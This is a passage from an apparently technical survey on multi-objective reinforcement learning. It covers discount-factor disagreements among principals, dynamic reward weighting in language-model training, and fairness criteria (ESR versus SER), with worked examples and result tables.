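The group could also add up the advantages tomorrow and then discount the total with its own factor, $\gamma_\Sigma$. That gives

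$$\gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2).$$

Dynamic consistency requires the two results to be equal for all $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. The weights are nonzero because each principal's preferences must make a difference, so $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ must both equal $\gamma_\Sigma$. The four axioms are therefore incompatible when the principals have different discount factors.

The way out is to let tomorrow's weights differ from today's. If principal $i$'s weight tomorrow is $w_i\gamma_i/\gamma_\Sigma$, the two expressions are equal again. Pitis proves that this update satisfies all four axioms after every history. If the discount factors are constant, rearranging the original sum shows why:

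$$\sum_i w_i\sum_t \gamma_i^t\, r_{i,t} \;=\; \sum_t\sum_i \big(w_i\gamma_i^t\big)\, r_{i,t}.$$

When each principal $i$ has a fixed weight $w_i$ and a personal discount factor $\gamma_i$, the weight on that principal's reward at step $t$ is $w_i\gamma_i^t$, so the less patient principal's share of the total weight shrinks over time.

Instead of its whole history, the agent needs to remember only one extra number per principal, the product of that principal's discount factors so far. If the discount factors are constant, the time step is enough. Pitis also allows them to depend on the state and action, in which case the agent has to keep the running products. When the state includes these numbers, the weighted reward is again an ordinary Markov reward.

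Critch's theorem also covers principals who differ in both beliefs and patience, because it allows any utility function for the whole run. If each principal's utility is a discounted sum of rewards, the two factors multiply, and the weight on principal $i$'s future value at step $t$ is

$$w_i\,\gamma_i^t\,P_i\big(o_{\le t}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<t})\big).$$

### Putting off work until tomorrow

Pitis illustrates the problem with a person who has two objectives, work and play. Each day, the person either plays, earning a reward of 0.5 on the play objective, or works, earning 0.3 on the work objective. The discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, because the benefits of work last, while the person cares little today about having fun tomorrow. Both objectives have a weight of 1.

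| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the person redoes the calculation tomorrow with equal weights, playing for one more day will again be worth 3.20 and working 3.00. This repeats every day, so the person never works and ends up with the worst plan in the table, worth 1.00.

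Updating the weights prevents this. After one day, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from now on is worth $0.9\times3.00 = 2.70$. Playing for another day and then working is worth $0.5\times0.5 + 0.9\times2.70 = 2.68$. The person therefore starts work as planned. These values are the original totals of 3.20 and 3.18 minus the 0.50 already earned from play on the first day.

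We can also compare the two activities one day at a time, because today's choice does not affect tomorrow's options. On the first day, play contributes 0.50 to the total and work 0.30. On the second day, play contributes 0.25 and work 0.27, and after that work pulls further ahead.

The example has only one state, so a stationary policy chooses actions with the same probabilities every day. A deterministic one must play every day or work every day, and a random one does no better than 3.00. No reward that depends only on the state and the action would make the best plan uniquely optimal, although each of the two objectives has a reward of that kind.

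### The first day decides for ever

The updated weights keep the person to the plan made on the first day. This helps someone who would otherwise never do any work, but the first day's preferences then decide what happens on every later day. After ten days, the weight on play is only about 0.3% of the weight on work. The person may enjoy playing on the eleventh day as much as on the first, but the agent gives that almost no weight because, on the first day, the person cared so little about play that far ahead.

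Pitis cites a result by Ferejohn and Page (1978) that dynamic consistency, together with mild conditions, makes the first period a dictator in this sense. The problem is more serious if the periods are generations, because people who have not been born cannot agree to the arrangement, as Bob agreed to the bet in which he lost his cake.

If each of infinitely many generations gets its own positive weight from the start, the weights have to shrink for their sum to be finite. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten generations have 99.9% of the total. If utilities are bounded, some finite number of early generations can therefore outweigh all later ones.

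Another option is to treat every period equally and maximise the long-run average of each day's discounted value. In Pitis's example, the best stationary policy by this standard is to work every day, which each day's decision-maker values at 3.00. But playing on the first day would raise that day's value to 3.20 without making any later day worse off. More generally, economists have shown that with infinitely many generations, no rule can always treat them equally and also accept every Pareto improvement.

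### Economists on collective discounting

Pitis's impossibility theorem closely resembles results in economics. Economists mostly study streams of consumption, while Pitis considers agents whose actions also change the state. Pitis cites Weitzman's *Gamma Discounting* (2001), in which averaging people's different discount rates produces a collective rate that falls over time.

Suppose, for example, that half the residents of a town have a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and the other half 0.9, the same factors as in the work and play example, and that they all benefit equally from a public project. On average, one unit of benefit is worth 0.70 if it arrives in a year, 0.53 in two years and 0.43 in three. The first year of waiting multiplies the value by 0.70, the second by 0.76 and the third by 0.81. This yearly factor approaches 0.9 because almost all the value placed on the distant future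 comes from the patient residents.

If the town recalculates this average every year, it can reverse its decisions. Suppose it can collect 10 units of benefit next year or 14 the year after. Today these options are worth $10\times0.70 = 7.0$ and $14\times0.53 = 7.4$, so the town plans to wait. A year later, taking 10 units immediately is worth 10 and waiting another year for 14 is worth 9.8, so the town takes the 10. With Pitis's updated weights of 0.5 and 0.9, taking the 10 at that point scores 14.0 and waiting scores 14.8, so the town keeps to its plan.

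The economists' declining rate and Pitis's changing weights both come from valuing a stream of benefits as a fixed weighted sum of the residents' values. The town only has to choose whether to continue with the original calculation or start a new one each year. Continuing keeps the plan consistent but gradually reduces the impatient residents' influence, while starting again restores their influence but leads the town to reverse its earlier plans.

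### Letting the past fade

Pitis proposes two compromises. The simpler one is to reset the weights every $N$ steps. The first decision-maker then controls only the next $N$ steps, but loses very little if $N$ is large, because discounting makes the distant future almost worthless to them. In the work and play example, playing once and then working for 30 days is worth more than 3.00, whatever happens afterwards. But each reset starts the calculation again, so the agent plays once every $N$ days.

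The other compromise, historical discounting, makes the change gradual. The agent stores a number $y_i$ for each objective, starting from the initial weight, and updates it by

$$y_i \;\leftarrow\; \eta\, y_i\,\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_\Sigma} + (1-\eta)\,w_i^{\text{now}},$$

where $w_i^{\text{now}}$ is the weight that the current decision-maker would choose. With $\eta = 1$, the first decision-maker stays in control for ever. With $\eta = 0$, each day's decision-maker starts afresh. In between, the influence of each past decision-maker gradually fades.

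If $\gamma_\Sigma = 0.9$ and preferences stay the same, setting $\eta = 0.95$ reduces the weight on play from 1 to 0.58 after one day, while the weight on work stays at 1. Work is better whenever the weight on play is below 0.6, so the agent plays once and then works, as in the original plan. The weight on play settles at about 0.11, whereas without historical discounting it would approach zero. If $\eta$ were 0.5, the weight would settle at 0.69 and the agent would never start work.

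Pitis also considers changing preferences. Over the first ten steps, the person gradually shifts from valuing constant play to valuing occasional play, which earns a reward only after a long enough break. The new play objective has the same discount factor as work, 0.9. The table shows the agent's best plan for different values of $\eta$, and what each plan is worth to the first day's decision-maker.

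| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.198 |
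| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With $\eta = 0.9$, the first decision-maker still gets 97% of the best possible value, and the agent adopts the new pattern of play after 15 steps, whereas with $\eta = 1$ it never does. Raising $\eta$ from 0.9 to 0.98 increases the first decision-maker's value by only 0.093, but makes later decision-makers wait 36 more steps for the pattern they prefer. The table does not give each plan's value to later decision-makers, so we can't use it to determine which $\eta$ is fairest.

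Historical discounting also makes the agent's behaviour depend on $\gamma_\Sigma$, the group's discount factor. In the original update, $\gamma_\Sigma$ rescales all the weights equally, so it does not affect the agent's choices. But the new rule adds fresh weights to old ones, so a smaller $\gamma_\Sigma$ makes the old weights relatively larger and lets earlier decision-makers keep their influence for longer. Pitis's theorem does not determine $\gamma_\Sigma$. One could set it to the highest individual discount factor, or choose it so that the weights always sum to one, but Pitis regards the choice as a question of values and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

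## Moving weights in the training of language models

Pitis's weights change because the objectives have different discount factors. Researchers who train language models also change objective weights over time, but usually because the model learns some objectives faster than others.

For example, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Within about 100 training steps, the model learned to keep almost all its answers within the limit, while its accuracy dropped. By then it had little left to learn from the length reward, which is a reason to move weight to correctness.

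Weights that follow learning progress are a means of optimisation and need not express anyone's priorities. For example, a training procedure may lower the weight on safety once the model has learned to give safe answers, without anyone having decided that safety matters less. Changing the weights in this way is harmless if a single policy is best on every objective, because that policy is best under any positive weights. But if the objectives conflict, as accuracy and brevity often do, the weights affect which trade-off the model learns.

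### Turning several rewards into one training signal

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm gives each one a total reward $r_j$, which is the weighted sum of its rewards. It then calculates the response's advantage,

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

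Dividing by the standard deviation can hide how many objectives a response satisfies. Suppose two responses are each scored 0 or 1 on two objectives. If one response fails both, the other gets the same advantage whether it satisfies one or both. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, GDPO, calculates a separate advantage for each objective before adding them up, so satisfying both counts for twice as much as satisfying one. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts.

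### Hypervolume and gradients

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, September 2025) proposed two ways to adjust reward weights during training. Its main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on the Math500 problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. An answer counted as clear if it marked its reasoning steps with words such as "first" and "second".

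The first method uses hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible scores a set of models dominates. With two objectives, it is an area. If two saved versions of a model score (0.8, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.7), each dominates the rectangle between its own score and (0, 0), and together the rectangles cover an area of 0.50. A new version that scores (0.7, 0.6) adds 0.02. After each training step, the method measures this increase, $\Delta HV$, and multiplies all rewards in the next step by

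$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV).$$

The hypervolume factor is 0.5 if the new version adds nothing and approaches 2 if it adds a lot. It multiplies all the user's weights equally, so the ratio between them never changes. *When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The factor should therefore cancel out under standard GRPO, and any difference it seems to make there is probably due to chance. Under REINFORCE, an older algorithm without this division, the factor changes the size of each update.

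The second method does change the ratio. Let $\nabla J_i$ be the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters to improve objective $i$ fastest. The method calculates

$$I_i = \nabla J_i\cdot\sum_k \nabla J_k, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i\,\exp(\eta I_i/\mu),$$

and rescales the weights to sum to one. The constants $\eta$ and $\mu$ control how fast they change. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others. An objective that conflicts with the rest loses weight, however much the user cares about it. In the experiment, the weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

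Lu, Wang and colleagues tested each of the two methods against three sets of fixed weights, using different training settings for each method. The table shows the results under GRPO, averaged over the versions on each run's Pareto front.

| Weights on accuracy, conciseness and clarity | Fixed, settings for the hypervolume test | With the hypervolume factor | Fixed, settings for the gradient test |
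|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.2%, 701 tokens | 85.0%, 619 tokens | 83.6%, 831 tokens |
| Equal | 83.2%, 687 tokens | 82.5%, 683 tokens | 83.0%, 861 tokens |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.7%, 650 tokens | 84.0%, 731 tokens | 83.5%, 842 tokens |

The gradient method reached 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens, matching the most accurate fixed weights in its own test with much shorter answers. But one fixed-weight run in the hypervolume test reached 83.7% with the same number of tokens. The gradient test used a falling learning rate and effectively switched off a limit on the size of updates, and these choices seem to have mattered as much as the weights. The same happened with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others. The gradient method reached 82.0% with 701 tokens, while fixed weights under the hypervolume test's settings reached 83.0% with 565.

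Under REINFORCE, the gradient method reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for the best fixed weights in the same test. Across the three algorithms, it reached its Pareto front about six steps earlier, out of roughly 70. However, it has to calculate a gradient for every objective, and a GRPO run took 24 hours, compared with 14 for the hypervolume method.

Both methods also gave better trade-offs than fixed weights on algebra problems and on writing secure database queries, and with models from the DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama families. They helped little with Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which consistently lost accuracy as their answers became shorter. Lu, Wang and colleagues suggest that these models had already reached their limits in pretraining or lacked the capacity to learn all the objectives. Changing the weights can move such a model between accuracy and brevity,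 but the two goals still conflict.

They also argue that fixed weights cannot reach non-convex regions of the Pareto front. Lu, Herman and Yu's theorem rules out such regions in finite problems with discounting, so the argument has to rely on limits on what a particular network can represent or what training can find.

### Weights based on how much the rewards vary

Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, from June 2026, avoids the extra gradients. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, calculate each objective's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its rewards in the current batch divided by their mean:

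$$CV_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{CV_k}{\sum_l CV_l}.$$

If an objective's reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the reward's coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. If the model satisfies one objective 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the coefficients are 1/3 and 3, which normalize to weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

The rule exists because small differences on a nearly learned objective may be noise. In one of He and colleagues' examples, only the first of four responses makes progress on a new objective, scoring 0.04 when the others score 0. On a nearly learned objective, the first response happens to be 0.03 below average and the second 0.03 above. With equal weights, GRPO gives the first response an advantage of 0 and the second 1.63, so it reinforces the wrong one. SAW gives the nearly learned objective a weight of only about 0.012, and the first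 response then ranks highest. GDPO has a similar problem with equal weights, because it scales up small differences on a nearly learned objective until they are as large as the differences on a new one.

He and colleagues tested SAW on calling software tools and on summarising Reddit posts, using models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. They compared it with equal fixed weights and with Lu, Wang and colleagues' gradient method.

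| Task | Algorithm | Equal weights | Gradient method | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, 1.5 billion parameters | GRPO | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% |
| Tool use, 1.5 billion parameters | GDPO | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
| Tool use, 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% |
| Tool use, 3 billion parameters | GDPO | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |
| Summaries, score out of 20 | GRPO | 18.20 | 18.76 | 18.80 |
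| Summaries, score out of 20 | GDPO | 18.80 | 18.94 | 19.07 |

SAW had the highest score in every row and made each training step less than 3% slower, whereas the gradient method made it 159–189% slower. But most of the gains are small. The averages are over four evaluations, not four training runs, so they don't show how much the results depend on chance during training. For the summaries, the same AI judge provided both the training rewards and the final scores.

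A reward that varies little can still carry important information. If 99% of a model's answers are safe, the safety reward has a coefficient of variation of only 0.1, but the remaining 1% may matter more than anything else in the batch. The coefficient also depends on the reward's zero point. If an objective succeeds 10% of the time and its reward is 1 or 2 instead of 0 or 1, policies rank the same on that objective, but the coefficient falls from 3 to 0.27. He et al. acknowledge this sensitivity. Designers can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities so that the user's preferences still count, although SAW still changes the ratio between the objectives' weights.

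### Weights that change what training rewards

Other rules change the weights because the right trade-off differs from case to case. A reward model is a network that predicts how people would rate a response. In 2024, the reward model ArmoRM combined separate scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and verbosity, using weights that depended on the prompt:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,r_i(x,y).$$

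Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $g$ is a gating network, a small network that outputs the weights. It learned from pairs of responses that people had compared, so the weights reflect which qualities decided those comparisons. The network can put more weight on correct code for a programming question and on safety for a request for dangerous information. These weights are state-dependent, with the prompt as the starting state, and don't depend on how far training has progressed. They can change which response is best.

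Weights can also depend on the response. Liu and colleagues, like some earlier researchers, pay the length reward only if the answer is correct:

| Response | Correctness plus length | Length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

The second rule is a nonlinear utility function that gives length a marginal weight of 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong. With GDPO and a 7-billion-parameter model, switching to this rule raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 53.1% to 57.7%. It also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, though that share had been 85.6% before training.

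Safety constraints are another reason to move the weights. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while using a multiplier to keep average harm below a limit. The multiplier is still a training tool, but somebody chose the limit, and that choice determines how much helpfulness the model should give up. Because the limit applies to the average, it can allow a few very harmful answers.

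Like SAW, a multiplier gives little weight to an objective that needs no more work, but the two differ most clearly when a model does badly. If every response in a batch were equally unsafe, the safety reward would have no variation, so SAW would give it no weight, while the multiplier would keep rising. The model would learn little under either method until some responses were safer than others. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a model to judge other models' answers, uses a rule between the two, raising the weight on each reward according to how far its average is below a target.

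Fixed weights are still usual, according to He and colleagues. The overview *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Kimi k1.5, whose developers added a length reward with an explicit weight. Some applications adjust only a few weights. *What to Edit Next* (2026), which suggests image edits to users, adjusts the weights on length and diversity and keeps the other three fixed. It limits the pressure for diversity because too much can make the model invent objects that are not in the image. Researchers also use multipliers to control length, as Li and colleagues did in one comparison.

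### Better learning or a different trade-off

A method that moves weights can beat equal weights simply because equal weights were a poor choice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, 2026) reduce an objective's weight as its average reward approaches the maximum. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, giving the full length reward to responses of up to 1,024 tokens and none to those beyond 2,048.

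| Method | Average accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 tokens |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 tokens |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 tokens |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 49.9% | 856 tokens |

Both methods with moving weights were more accurate than GDPO, but their answers were also much longer. A smaller fixed weight on length might have had the same effect, but Wang and colleagues did not test one. Comparing Wang and colleagues' method with SAW is more informative because their answers are almost equal in length. Their accuracy differs by 2.5 percentage points, but results varied by about two points between training runs, and each method was trained only two or three times.

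Trying one or two other fixed weights may not be enough. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers to competition problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it rose clearly only at 0.25.

Li and colleagues come closest to separating the two explanations. They trained a model to find events in videos, with rewards for format, accuracy and length. Their method chooses weights $\boldsymbol\alpha$ for each group of responses by minimising $\boldsymbol\alpha^\top C\boldsymbol\alpha$, where $C$ contains the correlations between the rewards in that group. This gives more weight to a reward that is negatively correlated with the others, usually length. They compared the method with four sets of fixed weights and with a single length multiplier, which they tuned to produce answers of about the same length. Accuracy here is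 the share of events for which the predicted and correct time spans overlap by at least half of their combined span.

| Weights on format, accuracy and length | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1, 2, 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 tokens |
| Fixed at 1, 2, 1 | 42.9% | 931 tokens |
| Fixed at 1, 1, 1 | 40.6% | 846 tokens |
| Fixed at 1, 2, 4 | 37.8% | 468 tokens |
| One length multiplier for the whole run | 40.2% | 556 tokens |
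| Separate weights for each group | 43.4% | 579 tokens |

A straight line between the second and fourth rows would give about 39% accuracy at 579 tokens. The method with separate weights beat that by more than four points, and its accuracy varied by only about 0.25 points across three training runs. An intermediate fixed weight could also beat the straight line, but it would need the same margin to match this result.

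However, the gain may come from treating prompts differently rather than from following the model's progress. The multiplier, which also changed during training but was the same for every prompt, did only slightly better than the line. Li and colleagues did not test their method's average weights as fixed weights. In groups where all three rewards varied, those averages were 0.15 on format, 0.39 on accuracy and 0.46 on length.

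To separate the explanations, researchers could train the same model in three ways:

1. Let the weights move, and record them.
2. Hold the weights fixed at their recorded average, and try a wide range of other fixed weights.
3. Use the recorded weights again, but in random order.

If some set of fixed weights performs as well as the moving ones, the method's only benefit is a better trade-off. If changing the weights in a random order works equally well, changing them helps but basing the changes on progress does not. All runs would need the same training settings, with several runs of each kind, and the models compared should give answers of similar length.

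In *ReCAST*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) control for total weight when training models that turn noise into an image over many steps. Their method gives each reward more weight at the steps where it is most informative but keeps its total weight at the level the user chose, so a gain cannot come from giving one reward more weight overall. They tested two sets of four rewards. The training rewards improved in one set and stayed about the same in the other, while scores from judges not used in training improved in both. Because the weights vary across the steps of making an image rather than across stages of learning, the result does not settle the question for language models.

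Moving the weights can also hurt performance. *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (Li, 2026) found that nearly constant weights delivered 342 megabits per second in a satellite scheduling task, compared with 103 for carefully tuned changing weights. The learning algorithm relied on a network that predicts future reward, and each change in the weights made those predictions out of date. GRPO has no such network, so language models trained with it may be less vulnerable to this problem.

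## One outcome or the average: which should count when objectives are people?

Whether to score each outcome (ESR) or the average outcome (SER) depends on what the agent should achieve, while how to change weights during training is mostly a technical question. The usual argument for ESR is that a patient with several objectives gets only one outcome and gains nothing from the average. This argument is less clear when each objective is a different person's return, because a fair chance of a benefit may be worth something to a person even if they don't receive the benefit.

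### Fairness before and after chance

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally. A full dose gives a patient a benefit of 1, and anything less gives 0. The hospital can always treat the first patient, toss a coin to choose between them, or try to stretch the dose into two full ones, which works half the time and otherwise ruins it.

| Plan | Average returns | Sum of the averages | Product of the averages (SER) | Average product (ESR) |
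|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always treat the first patient | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for the dose | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Try to stretch the dose | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With equal fixed weights, the three plans tie. SER with the Nash product ranks the coin toss above always treating the first patient because it compares the patients' expected outcomes, which economists call ex ante fairness. ESR compares what the patients end up with (ex post fairness), so it favours the stretched dose, which gives both the same outcome. Each criterion also ignores a difference that many people would care about. SER gives the coin toss and the stretched dose the same score, although the coin toss always cures one patient and leaves the other with nothing. ESR scores the coin toss no higher than a rule that never treats the second patient.

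In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a comparison like the one in the first two rows to object to Harsanyi's theorem. If society is indifferent between treating one patient and treating the other, Harsanyi's assumptions imply that it is also indifferent between choosing the first patient outright and tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second patient a chance. He therefore rejected the assumption that the group ranks lotteries by expected utility, which SER also violates.

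Harsanyi replied that a society should follow the same rules of rational choice under risk as an individual. The philosopher John Broome suggested describing the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair draw then counts as a different outcome from never being considered, so the group can value fairness and still maximise expected utility. An agent could do this under ESR by counting a fair chance as part of a person's return. If the chance is worth 0.1 to the loser, the coin toss gives returns of (1, 0.1), whose product is 0.1, while always treating the first patient still scores 0.

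Another problem is that an agent using SER may want to toss the coin again after it lands. The economist Mark Machina answered a similar objection with the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat. The losing child asks for another toss, and she can refuse because that child has already had a chance. The agent can also refuse to toss again if it remembers the first toss and treats it as final.

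Equal chances can satisfy SER even when outcomes are very unequal. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies systems such as taxi platforms, where many drivers share limited resources. It applies a concave fairness function to the drivers' average returns. The function treats all drivers alike and equals $c$ when every driver averages $c$. If the drivers are interchangeable, the platform can take any policy and shuffle the drivers' roles at random, which gives each driver the same average return. Because the function is concave, shuffling never lowers the score. Maximising fairness then reduces to maximising the average return across drivers and shuffling the roles.

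For example, suppose one plan flips a coin to give one of two identical drivers 100 and the other nothing, while a second plan gives both 45 for certain. Under SER, the coin flip scores 50 and the certain plan scores 45, even if the fairness function is the minimum, because SER averages each driver's outcomes before taking the minimum. Under ESR with the minimum, the coin flip scores 0 because one driver always gets nothing, and the certain plan still scores 45.

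### Taking turns within a run

When the agent acts only once, ESR can substantially lower people's average returns. In the earlier choice between (9,1), (4,4) and (1,9), it selects (4,4), although tossing a coin between the other two would give each person 5 on average.

If the agent faces the same choice twice in one run, it no longer has to choose between doing well under ESR and doing well under SER. Taking (9,1) once and (1,9) once gives a total of (10,10), while taking (4,4) twice gives (8,8). The first plan has the highest possible product under both criteria. With three choices, the best plan leaves one person ahead, because (19,11) has a higher product than (14,14), 209 to 196. If the agent tosses a coin to decide who is favored twice, the average is (15,15), which is also the best possible under SER. The same method satisfies both criteria for any larger number of choices.

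Switching can still reduce the average number of rides. In the three-step taxi example, one ride in each neighbourhood gives (1,1), while tossing a coin between serving only A and serving only B averages (1.5,1). With 100 steps, the taxi can give 50 rides in A, drive across, and give 49 in B. The coin toss averages (50, 49.5), so balancing every shift loses only half a ride on average.

Alternating therefore removes most of the conflict if the run is long, the agent can return to whoever is behind, and later benefits make up for earlier shortfalls. The changing multipliers in the monitoring problem rely on the same conditions. These conditions do not hold for a single dose that only one patient can have.

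Taking turns also makes somebody wait. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of distributing 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. Country A could receive 20,000 a month for the first two months and country B the same for the last two, or each country could receive 10,000 every month. Both schedules end with 40,000 each, so a welfare function that uses only the final totals scores them the same.

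Alamdari and colleagues therefore let the designer choose when to assess fairness. A status function $U$ records how well each person is doing after the history so far, $h_t$, and an aggregation function $W$ combines the records from the chosen times:

$$\text{fairness of a run} = W\big(U(h_{t_1}),\,U(h_{t_2}),\,\dots,\,U(h_{t_k})\big).$$

The times can be the end of the run (long-term fairness), regular intervals (periodic fairness), every step (anytime fairness), or whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million vaccines (bounded fairness). For example, we can take the smaller of the two countries' totals at the end of each month and add up the results. The table also includes a schedule that alternates between the countries.

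| Schedule | Smaller total after each month, in thousands | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two months for A, then two for B | 0, 0, 20, 40 | 60 |
| A and B in alternate months | 0, 20, 20, 40 | 80 |
| Equal shipments every month | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100 |

If we check only every two months, alternating scores the same as equal shipments (20 + 40 = 60). The right interval between checks depends on how long a country can wait without serious harm. Alamdari and colleagues score a policy by averaging the fairness of its runs, as in ESR. COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID vaccines, aimed to have participating countries progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm used past deliveries as an input.

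### Evidence that memory helps

In another example from Alamdari and colleagues, an agent shares 24 doughnuts among three children. The children eat the doughnuts immediately, so an agent that sees only the present cannot tell who has had fewer. If it chooses a child at random each time, each gets eight on average, which is perfectly equal under SER, but all three get exactly eight in only about 3.4% of runs. An agent that remembers each child's total can give all three exactly eight every time. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM, adds made-up variations of the agent's experiences to its training data. It learned fair policies from less experience than methods that used the full history or a neural network with memory.

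Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also argue for memory. They use the generalised Gini welfare function, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight:

$$u(\mathbf{x}) = w_1x_{(1)} + w_2x_{(2)} + \dots, \qquad x_{(1)}\le x_{(2)}\le\dots,\quad w_1>w_2>\dots>0.$$

The weights depend on rank, so a person's weight falls when they overtake somebody else. In one of their examples, the worse-off person has a weight of 0.8 and the better-off person 0.2, and the agent has already accrued rewards of (10,0) for the two people. It can now earn (0,10) or (5,5). If it considers only future rewards, the options score 2 and 5, so it chooses (5,5). With the accrued rewards included, the totals are (10,10) and (15,5), which score 10 and 7, so (0,10) is better.

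This shows that the agent has to count past rewards when it plans, but not that its policy needs memory. If every run reaches this state with (10,0), a stationary policy that always chooses (0,10) there does equally well. Siddique and colleagues define fairness by SER, and they prove only that the best policy with memory is at least as good as the best one without. In finite problems with discounted returns, stationary policies that can choose actions at random reach every attainable average. Memory can still help under ESR, or when a learner is limited to deterministic policies.

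Siddique and colleagues tested three versions of an algorithm based on envelope Q-learning: one without added memory, one that takes accrued reward as an input, and one that uses accrued reward and chooses actions at random. The tasks were managing populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resource on a grid, and choosing advertisements for seven products. They trained each method with five random seeds. Their methods scored higher on welfare than three standard multi-objective methods in all three tasks, and adding accrued reward improved fairness in the otter task.

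They also measured hypervolume, which reflects the range and quality of the available trade-offs, not how equal the returns are:

| Task (scale) | No added memory | With accrued reward | With accrued reward and random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otters and abalone ($10^4$) | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 2.91 ± 0.20 |
| Resource gathering ($10^5$) | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 24.40 ± 2.22 |
| Advertising ($10^9$) | 10.45 ± 2.40 | 10.51 ± 2.42 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

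Accrued reward helped most clearly in resource gathering, but the state in that task already included how many of each resource the agent had collected. The version without added memory therefore had much the same information, so most of the difference probably comes from something else, such as how the algorithm uses that information.

A deployed agent may already have a policy that ignores fairness. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave that policy unchanged and adjust its choices while it runs. They first train a second network, QFair, on recorded runs. It takes the state $s$ and accrued reward $\mathbf{A}$ and estimates how much each action will eventually add to welfare, using the telescoping reward described earlier. The adjusted policy is

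$$\pi'(a\mid s,\mathbf{A}) \;\propto\; \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\lambda\,Q(s,\mathbf{A},a)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the original policy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment.

Their stated goal is SER, and they say that maximising expected welfare cannot ensure fairness. But QFair's rewards add up to the welfare of a single run, so it is trained to maximise expected welfare, which is ESR.

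The experiments used 20 seeds for the otter task, 10 for a four-room navigation task, and 5 for a four-crop harvesting task. In the otter task, the adjusted policies produced the most equal populations and the largest minimum populations. The results for the crops were much weaker. Each cell in the table gives the total reward, followed by the reward from the crop that earned least.

| Learning algorithm | Trained on total reward | Same policy, adjusted by QFair | Trained on the Gini function |
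|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700.3; 0.01 | 804.1; 0.03 | 483.1; 52.12 |
| A2C | 599.8; 0.01 | 695.0; 0.02 | 613.5; 0.00 |
| DQN | 529.9; 0.09 | 638.9; 0.22 | 618.9; 0.05 |

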